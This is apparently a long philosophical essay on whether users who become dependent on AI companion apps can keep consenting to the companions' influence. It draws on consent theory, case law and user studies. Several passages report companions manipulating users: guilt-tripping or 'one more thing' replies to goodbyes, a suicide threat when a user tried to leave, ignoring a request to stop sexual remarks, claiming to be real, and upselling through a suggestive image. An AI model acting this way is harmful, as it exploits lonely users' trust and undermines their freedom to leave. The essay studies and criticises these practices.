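Presuming that dependent people can't consent would be dangerous, because the argument is easily extended to other groups. According to *Problems of Control* (2018), Charland's reasoning closely resembles that of English cases about people with anorexia who refused treatment, and could equally cast doubt on the decisions of people dependent on alcohol. *Addiction, Competence and Coercion* concludes that even in severe addiction, the conditions that would justify forcing someone into treatment rarely occur. Many users of AI companions are lonely, and it would be cruel to tell them that their own view of what comforts them does not count.

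The opposite mistake is to accept any "yes" from a competent adult. A company that helps make someone dependent can then benefit from that weakness by treating her agreement as permission, because she will agree more readily as her dependence grows.

Henden and Bærøe try to avoid both mistakes by comparing the harm that each presumption could do. If researchers presume that nobody addicted to heroin can consent, they may leave people on the street who would be safer in a trial. If they presume that everyone can, they may maintain the addiction of people who could have stopped. Henden and Bærøe therefore recommend judging each person's ability to consent by her own circumstances and beliefs.

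Researchers can judge each participant in a trial of a few dozen people, but companion apps have millions of users, and judging each of them would raise the privacy problem that Mahari and Pataranutaporn conceded. Each judgment might also be out of date within hours. Racine argues in *The voluntary nature of decision making in addiction* that voluntariness comes in degrees and can rise and fall with a person's cravings and her sense of how free she is to choose.

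Focusing on what is wrong with the individual can also hide her lack of options. In *Our Life Depends on This Drug*, Steel, Marchand and Oviedo-Joekes object to treating consent to heroin trials solely as a matter of competence when access to the treatment outside trials is so unequal. If a person joins a trial only because she can't get the treatment any other way, making it more widely available would do more for her freedom than assessing her competence. Similarly, someone who depends on an AI because she has nobody to talk to may need company more than an assessment of her capacity.

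Both mistakes are also easier to avoid with AI companions than in a heroin trial. If researchers decide that a person's consent is invalid, she usually loses the heroin. If Ruth's consent to sales pitches, or to pressure to skip a visit to her friends, is invalid, the company has to stop both, but she can keep the AI. Nobody has to declare her incompetent or decide how she should spend her evenings.

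This doesn't remove every conflict. Some people may enjoy the drama of a jealous companion that begs them to stay in, and a company that refused to provide one would deny them something they had chosen. The heroin debate suggests that such a person's consent would be more credible if she gave it at a calm moment, before the begging starts, and could have the same companion without the begging.

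## Does the first agreement, or simply carrying on, permit later influence?

The company might say it doesn't need Ruth to consent again in month eight, because she agreed in month one, before she became dependent, and has opened the app every day since. If the original agreement covers what the AI does now, or if using the app counts as agreeing again, it may not matter whether a dependent person can consent.

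### What decides the scope of consent

In *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, Woodard explains three theories of what a given consent permits through the example of a woman who tells a friend that he may stay in her summer house while she is away. The question is whether he may also bring his dog.

According to the intention account, he may bring the dog only if the owner meant to allow it. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen defend the closely related view that consent is an attitude that can exist even if nobody else is told about it. This approach is attractive because consent gives people control over what others may do to them, and they would have less control if their words could permit things they never meant to allow.

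But nobody can have every detail in mind. Manson, in a separate work also called *The Scope of Consent*, points out that a patient who lets a clinician take her blood permits him to use a syringe made in Scotland, even if she has no idea where it was made. People consent to types of action, and each type includes many particular actions. Manson compares this to asking for five red apples, a request that any five red apples would meet but green ones would not. Similarly, Ruth could permit the AI to hold conversations with her without knowing what it would write.

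Under the communication account, the friend does not have permission to bring a dog unless he understood that the owner was allowing it, even if the owner would have been delighted. Millum and Bromwich argue in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that the person who gives consent and the person who receives it must share an understanding of how the boundaries between them will change.

Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, defends an evidence account. If the owner says "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever, but the friend has a Labrador, it seems clear that he may bring it, even though she never intended to permit a Labrador. Dougherty concludes that the public meaning of what she did matters more than her private intention.

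Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, quotes the resulting "Due Diligence Principle". An action falls within the scope of someone's consent at a given time if and only if:

1. She has given consent and has not revoked it.
2. The reliable evidence the other person already has sufficiently supports the interpretation that she intended her consent to apply to this action.
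3. The reliable evidence he would have after making the enquiries he ought to make also supports it.

Evidence is reliable, in this sense, only if both people must reasonably accept that it bears on how to interpret the consent. It can include social conventions, their earlier conversations and what the friend knows about the owner's tastes. How much evidence the friend needs depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be.

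### Comforting, pleading and selling

Consider three things that Ruth's AI might do. It comforts her after a bad day, urges her to stay when she says goodbye, and recommends a product that another company has paid to promote. The theories give roughly these results:

| Act | Intention account | Communication account | Evidence account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting her | Permitted if she wanted emotional conversation | Permitted once she asks for sympathy | Permitted if she talks about her bad day |
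| Urging her to stay | Not permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted, unless she has asked for this |
| Recommending a paid product | Permitted only if she meant to accept advertising | Permitted only if she understood that this would happen | Depends on what she could reasonably expect |

Comforting someone rarely wrongs her, so the company would need Ruth's consent only if something were wrong with the comfort, for instance if the company had designed the AI's sympathy to make her need it.

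A person who says goodbye has made it clear what she wants, so urging her to stay is hard to justify on any of the accounts. The company could use Ichikawa's point about dinner parties. A host who yawns and says it's getting late is expressing a preference, not withdrawing her guests' permission to be in her house, so guests who linger are rude but aren't trespassing. Likewise, Ruth's goodbye doesn't cancel her consent to talking with the AI, and human friends often say "So soon?"

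This is a fair defence of a single friendly remark, which needs no consent anyway, but a weak one of an AI that tells Ruth it will suffer if she leaves. Nothing she did in the first month suggests that she wanted the AI to use her sympathy to overturn her decisions.

The accounts disagree most about whether Ruth consented to the product promotion. Suppose the terms of service allow the AI to promote other companies' products, but Ruth never read them. She didn't intend to permit this, and she and the company have no shared understanding about it, so the intention and communication accounts both imply that she did not consent. Under the evidence account, the company could argue that she accepted a document containing the clause. Ruth could reply that the company knows most customers don't read its terms, so her click is weak evidence of what she meant to allow.

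On the evidence account, the permission the company can claim may also shrink over time, even if Ruth withdraws nothing. In month one, the company knows almost nothing about her. By month eight, it has hundreds of hours of her conversations, in which she may often have said that she wants to get better at talking to people. It would then be much harder for the company to claim that she had agreed to let the AI talk her out of seeing her friends.

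Ichikawa thinks it strange that consent could change in this way. In one example, a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, and her doctor isn't sure she has understood. He looks into how she usually speaks and concludes that she did mean to agree. On Dougherty's account, the biopsy was outside the scope of her consent until the doctor did this research, even though she did nothing in the meantime. Ichikawa prefers to say that she consented all along and that the doctor had a separate duty to check. Operating without checking would have been careless, but it would not have been assault.

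In Ruth's case, this dispute mainly affects how we describe what the company does wrong. If it isn't clear whether she agreed to something, both views require the company to find out before doing it. Woodard's more practical objection is that Dougherty's principle is hard to use, because people have to weigh conventions, personality, past conversations and the stakes, and they will disagree about what is reasonable. Two friends can settle the question about the dog with a phone call, but a company that interprets millions of vague agreements by itself will be tempted to interpret them in its own favour.

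Permission can also expire, even if no one set a time limit. Manson imagines a woman who, when a man asks to kiss her, replies "Oh yes, darling, do!" He runs out of the room and returns 20 years later to claim his kiss. Almost nobody would think he still has permission. Manson also asks whether he would still have it after a week's holiday or a 40-minute bike ride, where the answer is less obvious.

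Ruth has talked to her AI every day, so her permission for it to talk to her hasn't lapsed. But months of talking about her day do little to renew a permission the company has never used, such as permission to advertise to her.

### Agreeing in advance to be manipulated

Some people want a companion that behaves badly. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) discusses Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set ChatGPT up as a boyfriend called Leo and asked for him to be "dominant, possessive, and protective yet sweet and naughty". If Leo sulks when she mentions another man, she requested that behavior, and on all three accounts she permitted it.

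Manipulation is, roughly, influence that exploits a person's feelings or weaknesses instead of giving her good reasons. People can agree to it in advance, even though it bypasses the judgment that consent is supposed to express. For example, a man might ask his sister to make him feel guilty whenever he skips the gym. He asks while thinking clearly, he knows roughly what she will do, it serves his own goal, and he can call it off.

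Fiction is another case in which people knowingly let something affect their feelings. Voinea and colleagues build on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory that readers of a novel play a game of make-believe, with the text as a prop that guides what they imagine. Someone watching a horror film about venomous snakes can feel afraid without believing a snake is nearby. Ayrin likewise said she didn't believe Leo was real, although his effects on her life were. On this view, she can be moved by him without being deluded, and she can knowingly choose a jealous boyfriend as a character.

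However, a novelist can't rewrite the book while someone is reading it. Ayrin and the chatbot make up their story together, and the chatbot invented Leo's two other lovers. The company can monitor how people use the system, restrict what it generates and change its personality. Voinea and colleagues conclude that companies are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harms from chatbots, even though they can't control every output.

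The comparison with fiction also helps show where a user's permission stops. Someone who buys a ticket to a horror film agrees to be frightened, but not to be locked in the cinema. Leo's jealousy of an imaginary rival is part of the story, but if it makes Ayrin cancel a real dinner or pay for another month, it affects her life outside it. She might want that too, but asking for a possessive character is not good evidence that she does.

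It is especially hard to consent in advance to manipulation that targets the decision to leave. The man who asked his sister to nag him can tell her to stop. If he had also asked her to talk him out of doing so, he would have much less protection against the arrangement going wrong. A user who asks for a companion that begs her not to leave takes the same risk. Her consent would be more credible if she could always leave without an argument, for example by pressing a delete button that doesn't notify the character.

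An AI companion may not stop when a user tells it to. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were aged 18 to 25. One woman told her companion to stop making sexual remarks, and it apologised but then did it again. When another woman made the same complaint, her companion replied that sexuality was part of its nature.

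Users may also choose a character without knowing what it is like. One woman in the study began a relationship with a character that another user had based on a figure from a book she didn't know. He seemed a gentleman at first, but later he insulted her and told her not to wear a dress to a party. She picked him, as the company could point out, just as Ayrin picked Leo, but Ayrin asked for possessiveness, whereas this woman discovered it after she had become involved.

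The fiction defence is also weaker if the AI denies that it is fictional. Character.AI warns users that everything its characters say is made up. But a companion in Chen and Hiniker's study, on a different service, told its user that its existence was "simply the truth". Another participant asked her companion whether he would find her if he came into the real world. He said he would, and she concluded that he "probably really did love me". If a user has stopped treating the relationship as make-believe, the company can't excuse the character's behaviour by saying she knowingly entered a story.

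### When staying counts as consent

Some companies' terms treat continued use as acceptance of new conditions. Consent inferred from conduct is called tacit consent, and philosophers have long argued about when it is genuine. John Locke used it in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) to explain why people must obey a government they never promised to obey. He argued that anyone who uses any part of a government's territory, even just by travelling on the highway, tacitly consents to its laws.

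David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on small daily wages has no free choice about leaving his country. He argued that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he jumped off.

Unlike a passenger carried aboard asleep, Ruth chose to board. She is more like someone who joined a short trip around the harbour and finds herself in the middle of the ocean. The company can cite her choice when it relies on her first agreement. But that choice doesn't help it show that she consents by staying, because a passenger in mid-ocean will stay on the ship whatever she thinks of the captain.

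In *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976), the philosopher A. John Simmons explained when silence does amount to consent. He imagined a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks. The members have consented, according to Simmons, because the situation meets five conditions:

1. They know that the chairman is asking for their consent.
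2. They have a reasonable period in which to object, and they know how to do it.
3. It is clear when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for them.

If the chairman had asked anyone who objected to signal it by cutting off an arm, the members' silence would have told him nothing.

Ruth's continued use fails several of these tests. When she opens the app in the evening, nobody asks whether she still accepts the company's influence, and there is no deadline after which her silence counts as a yes. Closing the account may take only a few taps, but she would then face the panic she feels during outages. Whether that panic is harmful enough to fail Simmons's fifth condition depends on how severe it is and how long it lasts. That condition resembles Henden's requirement of an acceptable alternative.

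The company can fail to meet the first three conditions even with users who could leave easily. A man who uses an AI companion for ten minutes a week and wouldn't miss it has not consented to a new clause if he doesn't know the company added it. Dependence is therefore a second problem, in addition to the company's failure to ask users a clear question.

Conduct can still permit some things. If Ruth types that she has had an awful day, she is plainly inviting the AI to reply, and probably to comfort her. But that doesn't permit whatever else the company would like to do during the conversation.

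### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

Whether staying is a free choice depends partly on what happens when people try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues tested six popular apps by having a language model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app.

In the five apps not focused on wellness, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative by the researchers' definition. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

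The sixth app, Flourish, is designed for wellbeing and run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared social purpose. None of its 200 replies was manipulative, which shows that an AI companion can politely let people leave.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work on people. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat with an AI for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person received one of six randomly chosen replies and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

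| The AI's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average extra time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm and peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Says it wants to tell the user "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Says the user is leaving too early | 0.98 | 43 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs her | 0.93 | 42 |

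Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger led people to write more messages in response to all the manipulative replies. Enjoyment wasn't why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of these, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely. One participant, whose AI had described grabbing them by the arm, offered to come back after eight that evening.

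The delays were short, and the participants had only just met the AI. They were also leaving a conversation, which is much easier than leaving a relationship. In a further experiment, "one more thing" worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. This suggests the trick doesn't depend on a bond, but we can't infer from it how someone like Ruth would respond after eight months.

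Another experiment bears more directly on tacit consent. Researchers showed 1,137 people the same manipulative replies and a neutral one. Participants recognised "one more thing", the tactic that kept people longest, as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but it made them no more inclined to stop using the app or criticise it to others. A company therefore can't take a lack of complaints as a sign that its users have agreed to be treated this way.

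### Breaking up with an AI companion

Chen and Hiniker's interviews give a better idea of what ending a relationship is like. The woman whose companion had objected to her dress eventually tried to break up with him, and he threatened to kill himself if she left. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship. A second woman decided to delete her companion once her exams were over, and the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". A man who tried to leave the app Kindroid went back because the moving, talking characters seemed so lifelike.

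Some companions also made users feel responsible for them. One repeatedly asked a woman whether she really loved him, and responded with disbelief when she swore she did. She came to think he might need company more than she did. For someone in her position, leaving could feel like abandoning somebody, even if the app has a cancellation button.

With only 16 participants, some of whom had posted publicly about their relationships, the study can't show how common any of this is. Six of the 16 relationships had already ended, so not everyone stayed. *Digital Companionship* (2025) also reports that some deeply invested users felt fully in control. They liked knowing they could pause or end the relationship whenever they wanted, and one spoke of the "right to turn Replika off".

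For such people, staying may well be a free choice. But a user may open the app every night because she is happy or because she can't face leaving, and the company can't tell which from continued use alone.

Researchers have proposed that companies make leaving easier. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully. Namvarpour and colleagues propose an "ease of exit" rule for teenagers' chatbots, under which conversations end naturally and a chatbot's apparent feelings never oblige the user to stay. If adults' companions followed the same rule, adults' continued use would be somewhat better evidence of what they want, though dependent users would still find it painful to leave.

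### Telling the AI more as the relationship grows

The "temporal mismatch" that Zhan and colleagues identified matters here too, because users disclose more as they become attached, but they gave their consent before the attachment formed. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) attributes such disclosure to the trust or even empathy that users come to feel towards the system. Unlike a human confidant, the system can store and analyse everything they tell it indefinitely, and its maker may have access too.

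The AI may also ask users to tell it more about themselves. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study told his companion he was feeling down and, after some conversation, said her words had helped. She then asked him to tell her more about how he felt now. Another participant said that her companion followed everything she said with a new question, and that she grew fonder of it as it learned about her.

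By month eight, the company may know which friend Ruth envies and what she fears at night. It could argue that she renews her consent with every message, because she chooses what to write and knows the app keeps it. This is a reasonable argument that she consents to storage, especially since she enjoys the companion remembering what she tells it.

The argument is much weaker when applied to how the company uses what she writes. Register and colleagues draw on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit the setting. A doctor who tells a stranger about a patient's illness breaks confidentiality, even though the patient gave him the information freely. Similarly, Ruth may be happy for the AI to remember that she fears being alone so that it can comfort her, but that doesn't mean she has agreed to let it use that fear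 to keep her from logging off.

### Advertising inside the conversation

Disclosure matters most when the company has something to sell. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, argues that the law should prohibit undisclosed advertising in emotional conversations with AI. People talk to a companion to be understood or reassured, and they don't expect it to bargain with them. An advertisement in the companion's voice sounds like a friend, which makes the hidden motives that worry Shevlin harder to spot. It can also draw on what the user has just confided, with little need to guess her interests from her browsing.

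Figueroa's main example is a test of Replika by the legal scholar Claire Boine, who had set the app to friendship mode. Within three minutes of her downloading it, and after only 16 messages, the companion said it missed her and offered to send a selfie. It then produced a blurred, sexually suggestive picture and invited her to buy a subscription to see it clearly. Boine had no bond with the companion yet, so dependence can't explain what was wrong. By choosing friendship mode, she had given the company clear evidence that she didn't want this, so the evidence account would put the picture outside her consent from the start.

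This is one person's experience of one app, and Figueroa discusses users' expectations but doesn't measure how many people share them. A user of a free companion app might well expect it to earn money. Three of the apps that De Freitas and colleagues studied carried advertisements, and all except Flourish sold paid extras. A user who sees a labelled advertisement beside the chat knows what it is, and it is fairly easy to argue that she accepted it along with the free service.

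Selling through the relationship itself is harder to defend. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study described an AI boyfriend who would get angry and block her, so she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, and she then had to pay to continue. We can't tell from her account whether the company designed the quarrels to make her pay. But she was paying to repair a relationship that the product had just damaged, which is very different from agreeing to pay for a chat service.

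## Why ask for renewed consent when spouses and friends do not?

A woman who has been married for 40 years may lie awake when her husband spends a night in hospital. She depends on him emotionally, as Ruth does on her AI. She married him before she needed him, and she might now find it almost unbearable to leave. Yet nobody expects him to ask every few months whether she still consents to his influence. If Ruth loves her AI in much the same way, the company can fairly ask why it should meet a standard that nobody applies to husbands.

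### Depending on others and thinking for oneself

Philosophers who defend "relational autonomy" would take the company's question seriously. They argue that people become able to run their own lives through their relationships, and that an autonomous person need not make up her mind alone. A child learns to form opinions because adults ask for them and listen. An adult deciding whether to leave her job may discover what she wants only by talking to a friend. On this view, Ruth's habit of thinking aloud with her AI could make her more autonomous.

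The ethics of care, which Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings developed in the 1980s, starts from the fact that everyone needs care at some point. Much of that care begins without any agreement, as when a daughter looks after her father. If she asked him each month to confirm that he still wanted her help, he might conclude that she wanted to stop. Asking for renewed consent can therefore damage a good relationship.

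These arguments show that dependence alone doesn't make consent invalid. If it did, hardly any long marriage would be consensual. But relational theorists also hold that a relationship can make someone less autonomous, as when a man mocks his wife's opinions until she stops voicing them. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who give care have power over those who receive it, so care ethicists expect them to attend closely to what the other person needs. A friend who cared about Ruth in this sense would not tell her to skip a visit to her other friends, whatever she had agreed to.

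Marriage also supports the company's case less than it seems to. English judges long followed the 17th-century judge Matthew Hale, who wrote that a woman consented to sex by marrying and could not retract that consent. The House of Lords rejected his doctrine only in 1991. A husband now needs his wife's consent each time, however long they have been married. Spouses don't have to renew the marriage itself, but they constantly ask each other for things, and either can refuse a request without ending the marriage. Ruth's contract only lets her use the service or leave it.

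### What people in AI relationships say

For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43, and analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. They focused on companions that run on general assistants, mainly ChatGPT. Members of these communities preferred not to be called "users", because they felt the word belittled their relationships.

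One interviewee called the relationship "the most healing one that I had until now, in my life, with anyone". Another said of their companion, "he's not human and he doesn't love me back", and had no problem with that. A participant whose husband had asked for the AI relationship to end told him it took nothing away from him. Another said the AI had helped them "to be more social with humans", which is what Ruth hoped for when she signed up.

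None of the 13 people set out to start a romance. Several began with job applications, questions about work, or creative writing. In some cases the AI introduced the romance, for example by suddenly calling the person "wife" or "husband", and people treated this as the start of the relationship. If they welcomed it, they agreed to a romance, but later than they accepted the terms of service. Most human relationships also involve agreeing at several points, and the first agreement is rarely the most important.

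An AI companion can deeply influence a user. One participant left a religion partly because of a companion's influence. A husband or close friend might have the same effect, and we would need to know much more about the conversations to judge whether the influence was good.

These accounts are good evidence that some adults value an AI relationship and understand what it is. They are weak evidence of how often such relationships go wrong, since Lee and colleagues recruited most people through communities that support AI relationships. Chen and Hiniker heard about worse experiences, but also about ambiguous ones. When one woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, her AI companion said they might not understand how precious that kind of emotional fulfilment was to her. A friend might have said the same, so any reason to treat the AI differently would have to come from the rest of the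 relationship.

### The sister who gave away her fortune

English courts have dealt with one-sided dependence for centuries through the doctrine of undue influence, which lets them set aside agreements and gifts obtained through a relationship of trust or dependence. The leading case is *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), which Allen (2022) describes in detail.

In 1868 a priest introduced Miss Allcard, who was 26 and had just inherited money from her father, to an Anglican sisterhood that helped London's poor. She joined in 1870, and later took a vow of poverty and promised to obey the Mother Superior, Miss Skinner. The sisterhood's rule on property, quoted in an 1887 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, required a sister to give up everything "of her own free will". Miss Allcard made her largest gifts between 1871 and 1874. She could not seek outside advice without permission,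 and when she spoke of leaving, Miss Skinner told her that she was bound for life. She left in 1879, and in 1885 she sued to recover gifts worth £10,171, roughly £1.3 million in 2020 money.

The trial judge, Mr Justice Kekewich, ruled against her. He thought the most important moment was when she first learned of the sisterhood's vows and rules, and he found that she had acted with "intelligent intention" after talking to her brother, a barrister. The Spectator reported that the evidence showed she was unusually intelligent. Kekewich's reasoning is close to the company's argument about Ruth, that a competent adult joined after finding out what was involved.

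Miss Allcard appealed over two gifts of railway stock from 1874. The Court of Appeal disagreed with Kekewich about the influence. The judges found no sign that anyone had pressed her to join or that Miss Skinner had kept the money for herself, and Lord Justice Lindley said Miss Allcard had chosen the life freely. But they presumed that the sisterhood had influenced the gifts, and the sisterhood could not prove otherwise. Lord Justice Bowen said her original intention was relevant but "not the crucial fact". The court had to look at her condition when she made each gift.

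Allen criticises Kekewich for analysing only the earliest stage of the relationship, and so never examining how the influence might later have become improper. A company makes the same mistake when it answers every complaint by pointing to Ruth's first click.

Miss Allcard still lost, because she had waited six years after leaving the sisterhood before asking for her money back. The judges held her silence against her only from the time she was outside and free of its influence, not for the years she had stayed without objecting. By the same reasoning, Ruth's silence would start to count as agreement only after she had left the app and recovered.

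### When a gift calls for an explanation

English courts now presume undue influence if one person placed trust and confidence in another and then made a gift or agreement that "calls for an explanation". In some relationships, such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client, judges presume the influence without further proof. They do not presume it in marriage, but a wife can still try to show that she placed this kind of trust in her husband.

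The doctrine can apply to friends and neighbours too. *Hammond v Osborn* (2002) concerned Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher who lived alone and could hardly get about. A neighbour, Susan Osborn, did his shopping and later cooked his meals. He offered several times to give her his investments, and in 1999 she cashed them in and received £297,005, almost 92% of his liquid assets. The trial judge found he had meant to give her the money. But she never told him how much it came to or how little it would leave him, and the Court of Appeal set the gift aside.

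A recipient can keep such a gift by proving that the giver made it only after "full, free and informed thought", usually by showing that the giver had independent advice. Courts don't require proof that the recipient did anything wrong. They intervene to stop people from abusing relationships of this kind, even if the particular neighbour or Mother Superior was kind and honest.

So the objection is mistaken about human relationships. Friends may influence each other as they like in small matters, but courts look again when the stakes are high and one friend depends on the other. In Miss Allcard's case, Lord Justice Lindley exempted from this scrutiny gifts that friendship, charity or other ordinary motives would explain. Under the same rule, most of Ruth's conversations with the AI would not require renewed consent. Nor would paying for an ordinary subscription, taking the AI's advice about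 a film, or telling it about her day. But her agreement from month one would not be enough if she gave up her friends or spent her savings because the AI had urged her to.

This is a moral comparison, since undue influence covers gifts and contracts and would give Ruth no remedy for a missed evening with friends. The doctrine can also produce unfair results. Allen argues that courts have never explained clearly when religious influence becomes improper, so judges may take back a gift from an honest church even though the believer gave it sincerely. A vague rule about AI influence could likewise penalise a company for an attachment that only benefited the user.

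### Why therapists may not accept a yes

Therapy resembles Ruth's daily life more than convent life does. A client talks about herself every week to someone who listens warmly and asks for little besides a fee. She often comes to depend on these conversations, and a good therapist expects this.

The counselling profession handles clients' dependence partly by renewing consent. The American Counseling Association's 2014 ethics code treats consent as an ongoing process, so counsellors should discuss and document it throughout counselling. Suppose a client comes for help with insomnia, and after three months the therapist wants to explore her childhood. He should explain what this involves and ask whether she wants to do it, because she may have agreed only to talk about sleep.

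The American Psychological Association's code forbids psychologists from having sex with current clients, or with former clients for at least two years after therapy ends, even if the client is a competent adult who suggested it. The client's feelings may have grown out of the treatment, the therapist knows the client's fears, and a client who refuses could lose the help they rely on. Since the relationship could easily have produced the client's consent, the profession doesn't let therapists rely on that consent.

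Manzini and colleagues suggest that developers of AI assistants could learn from therapists, who combine friendliness with emotional distance. But the comparison has limits. Therapists are barred from having sex with patients because it would wreck the treatment the patients came for. Ayrin, who set up ChatGPT as her boyfriend Leo, wanted a romance from the start, so that reason doesn't apply to Leo's flirting. It applies better to acts that work against what the person came for, such as steering Ruth away from human company when she joined to get better at being with people.

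### Which relationship does an AI companion resemble?

People judge the same act differently depending on the relationship. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, divide the things people do for each other into four functions:

- Care means meeting someone's needs without expecting repayment.
- Transaction means exchanging benefits and keeping track of who owes what.
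- Hierarchy means that one person directs and the other follows.
- Mating covers sex and romance.

Friendship is mainly about care, while a job combines hierarchy with transaction. In earlier research on Americans, people's expectations about these functions predicted their moral judgments better than how close or how closely related two people were. Earp and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refuses to talk about a user's loneliness, which is sensible for a maths tutor but callous for a wellness app.

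Ruth's companion behaves like a caring friend, but she has it only because she pays a company. Earp and colleagues call this a layered relationship and compare it to the arrangement between parents, a nanny and a child. The parents pay the nanny, who has a caring relationship with the child. If the parents can no longer afford the nanny, they will try to prepare the child for the change because they love the child. An AI provider has no such concern for the user, and will look after her only as far as this suits its business or the law requires.

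A closer comparison might be an agency that sends a paid visitor to a lonely man every afternoon. The agency writes what she says, listens to the conversations, and can replace her at any time. He may get a great deal from her visits. But most of us would want strict limits on what the agency could have her sell him, and would not accept the form he signed before the first visit as an answer to every complaint.

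Manzini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, argue that a relationship with an AI assistant should at least respect benefit, human flourishing, autonomy and care, without choosing a single human relationship as the model. They doubt that accepting terms and conditions at first use covers every case, because people can't yet anticipate all the ways they will use a general assistant. They ask for research into how to respect users' autonomy over time without exhausting them with requests. They also concede that someone may want an AI precisely because it is unlike a person, which limits how much we can conclude from comparisons with human relationships.

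### A partner with no needs

Critics of AI companionship often object that it is one-sided. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) reviews arguments that AI relationships lack the mutual disclosure, negotiation and sacrifice that human relationships involve. Earp and colleagues add that an AI has no welfare for the user to look after, though they treat this as an assumption about current systems.

One-sidedness alone is a weak reason to ask for renewed consent. A newborn gives its parents no care in return, and a man may love his wife for years after dementia has left her unable to recognise him. A one-sided relationship may be poorer than a mutual one, but many people reasonably choose it, including the interviewee who knew the companion felt no love.

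The AI's lack of needs matters more because it removes a restraint. A husband who keeps pressing his wife to drop her friends risks making her angry and losing her respect, and he cares about both. Manzini and colleagues point out that an AI is invulnerable to disappointment, anger and feelings of betrayal, which ordinarily keep people in check. Ruth's anger can affect the company only if she pays less or complains, and experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may do neither, even after a reply they recognise as manipulative.

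Users can feel obligations towards the AI. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of the harms people experience in these relationships, reports that some users worried about whether they had done enough to return the AI's care, and others were upset when it seemed to pay them too little attention. This kind of harm most often appeared alongside treating the AI as a genuine companion. Lee and colleagues describe AI companions that voiced a fear of "disappearing", and this often strengthened the bond. So Ruth may feel the full pull of a mutual relationship without the protection of having a partner who can be hurt or ashamed.

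### A relationship with no natural ending

Human relationships end when people die, move away or lose interest in each other, but an AI companion can carry on indefinitely. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the traits that may harm users. It suggests that a companion without a natural ending can trap people who feel responsible for it. One Replika user quoted in the paper realised that the companion depended on being talked to, and asked how to make sure that the companion could "go on without me". The user then found it hard to talk to her at all.

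Knox and colleagues present their claims as hypotheses for others to test. The difference between AI and human relationships is also smaller than it looks, because most people who marry hope to stay married until one of them dies, and friendships have no end date either. If consent stayed valid only in relationships with a planned ending, consent to most marriages would not stay valid.

Human relationships have interruptions. A friend gets tired and goes home, or goes away for two weeks, and a person may notice how she feels without him. The psychologists' code goes further, telling therapists to stop treatment once a client no longer needs it or is not benefiting from it. Ruth's AI is available whenever she is awake, so she gets few chances to reconsider the relationship unless somebody creates them.

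That is a reason to build pauses into the relationship, but not to treat Ruth's consent as expired after a fixed time. Forced endings would also do harm. Knox and colleagues recall the distress many children felt when their Tamagotchis, digital pets from the 1990s, died of neglect. In some versions, a well-kept Tamagotchi grew up, found a partner and left home. An AI companion could have a similarly happy departure, but this might not much comfort an adult who has confided in it for years.

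### A company that profits

An AI provider usually earns more the longer people stay, and can design the AI to encourage that. But profit doesn't by itself make influence wrong. Therapists and nannies also earn their living from people who depend on them, and therapists have a financial reason to keep a client coming. Society usually lets them charge but restricts what they may do with the client's trust.

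An AI companion is unusual because the company gains from a relationship that seems to be between the user and the AI. Courts have dealt with something similar in cases where a husband persuades his wife to offer their home as security for his business debts. The bank gains from her trust in her husband without having asked for it. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords held that a bank in this position can't simply rely on her signature and must take reasonable steps to make sure that somebody has explained the risks to her. An AI company has less excuse than the bank because it also controls what the companion says.

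Families can benefit from dependence too, as companies could point out. A man may stay with his wife for her money, and a mother may encourage her son's dependence because she fears being alone. Courts can examine gifts between relatives for this reason. But a company can test thousands of versions of a reply on its users and keep whichever makes them stay longest, which a mother with one son cannot do.

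### When the companion changed or disappeared

The provider can also change or remove the partner. In Earp and colleagues' terms, Replika's companion offered care and romance until Luka suspended erotic role-play in early 2023, and only care afterward. Manzini and colleagues quote a user who felt their partner had "got a lobotomy". Some people also believed the change had harmed the companion itself.

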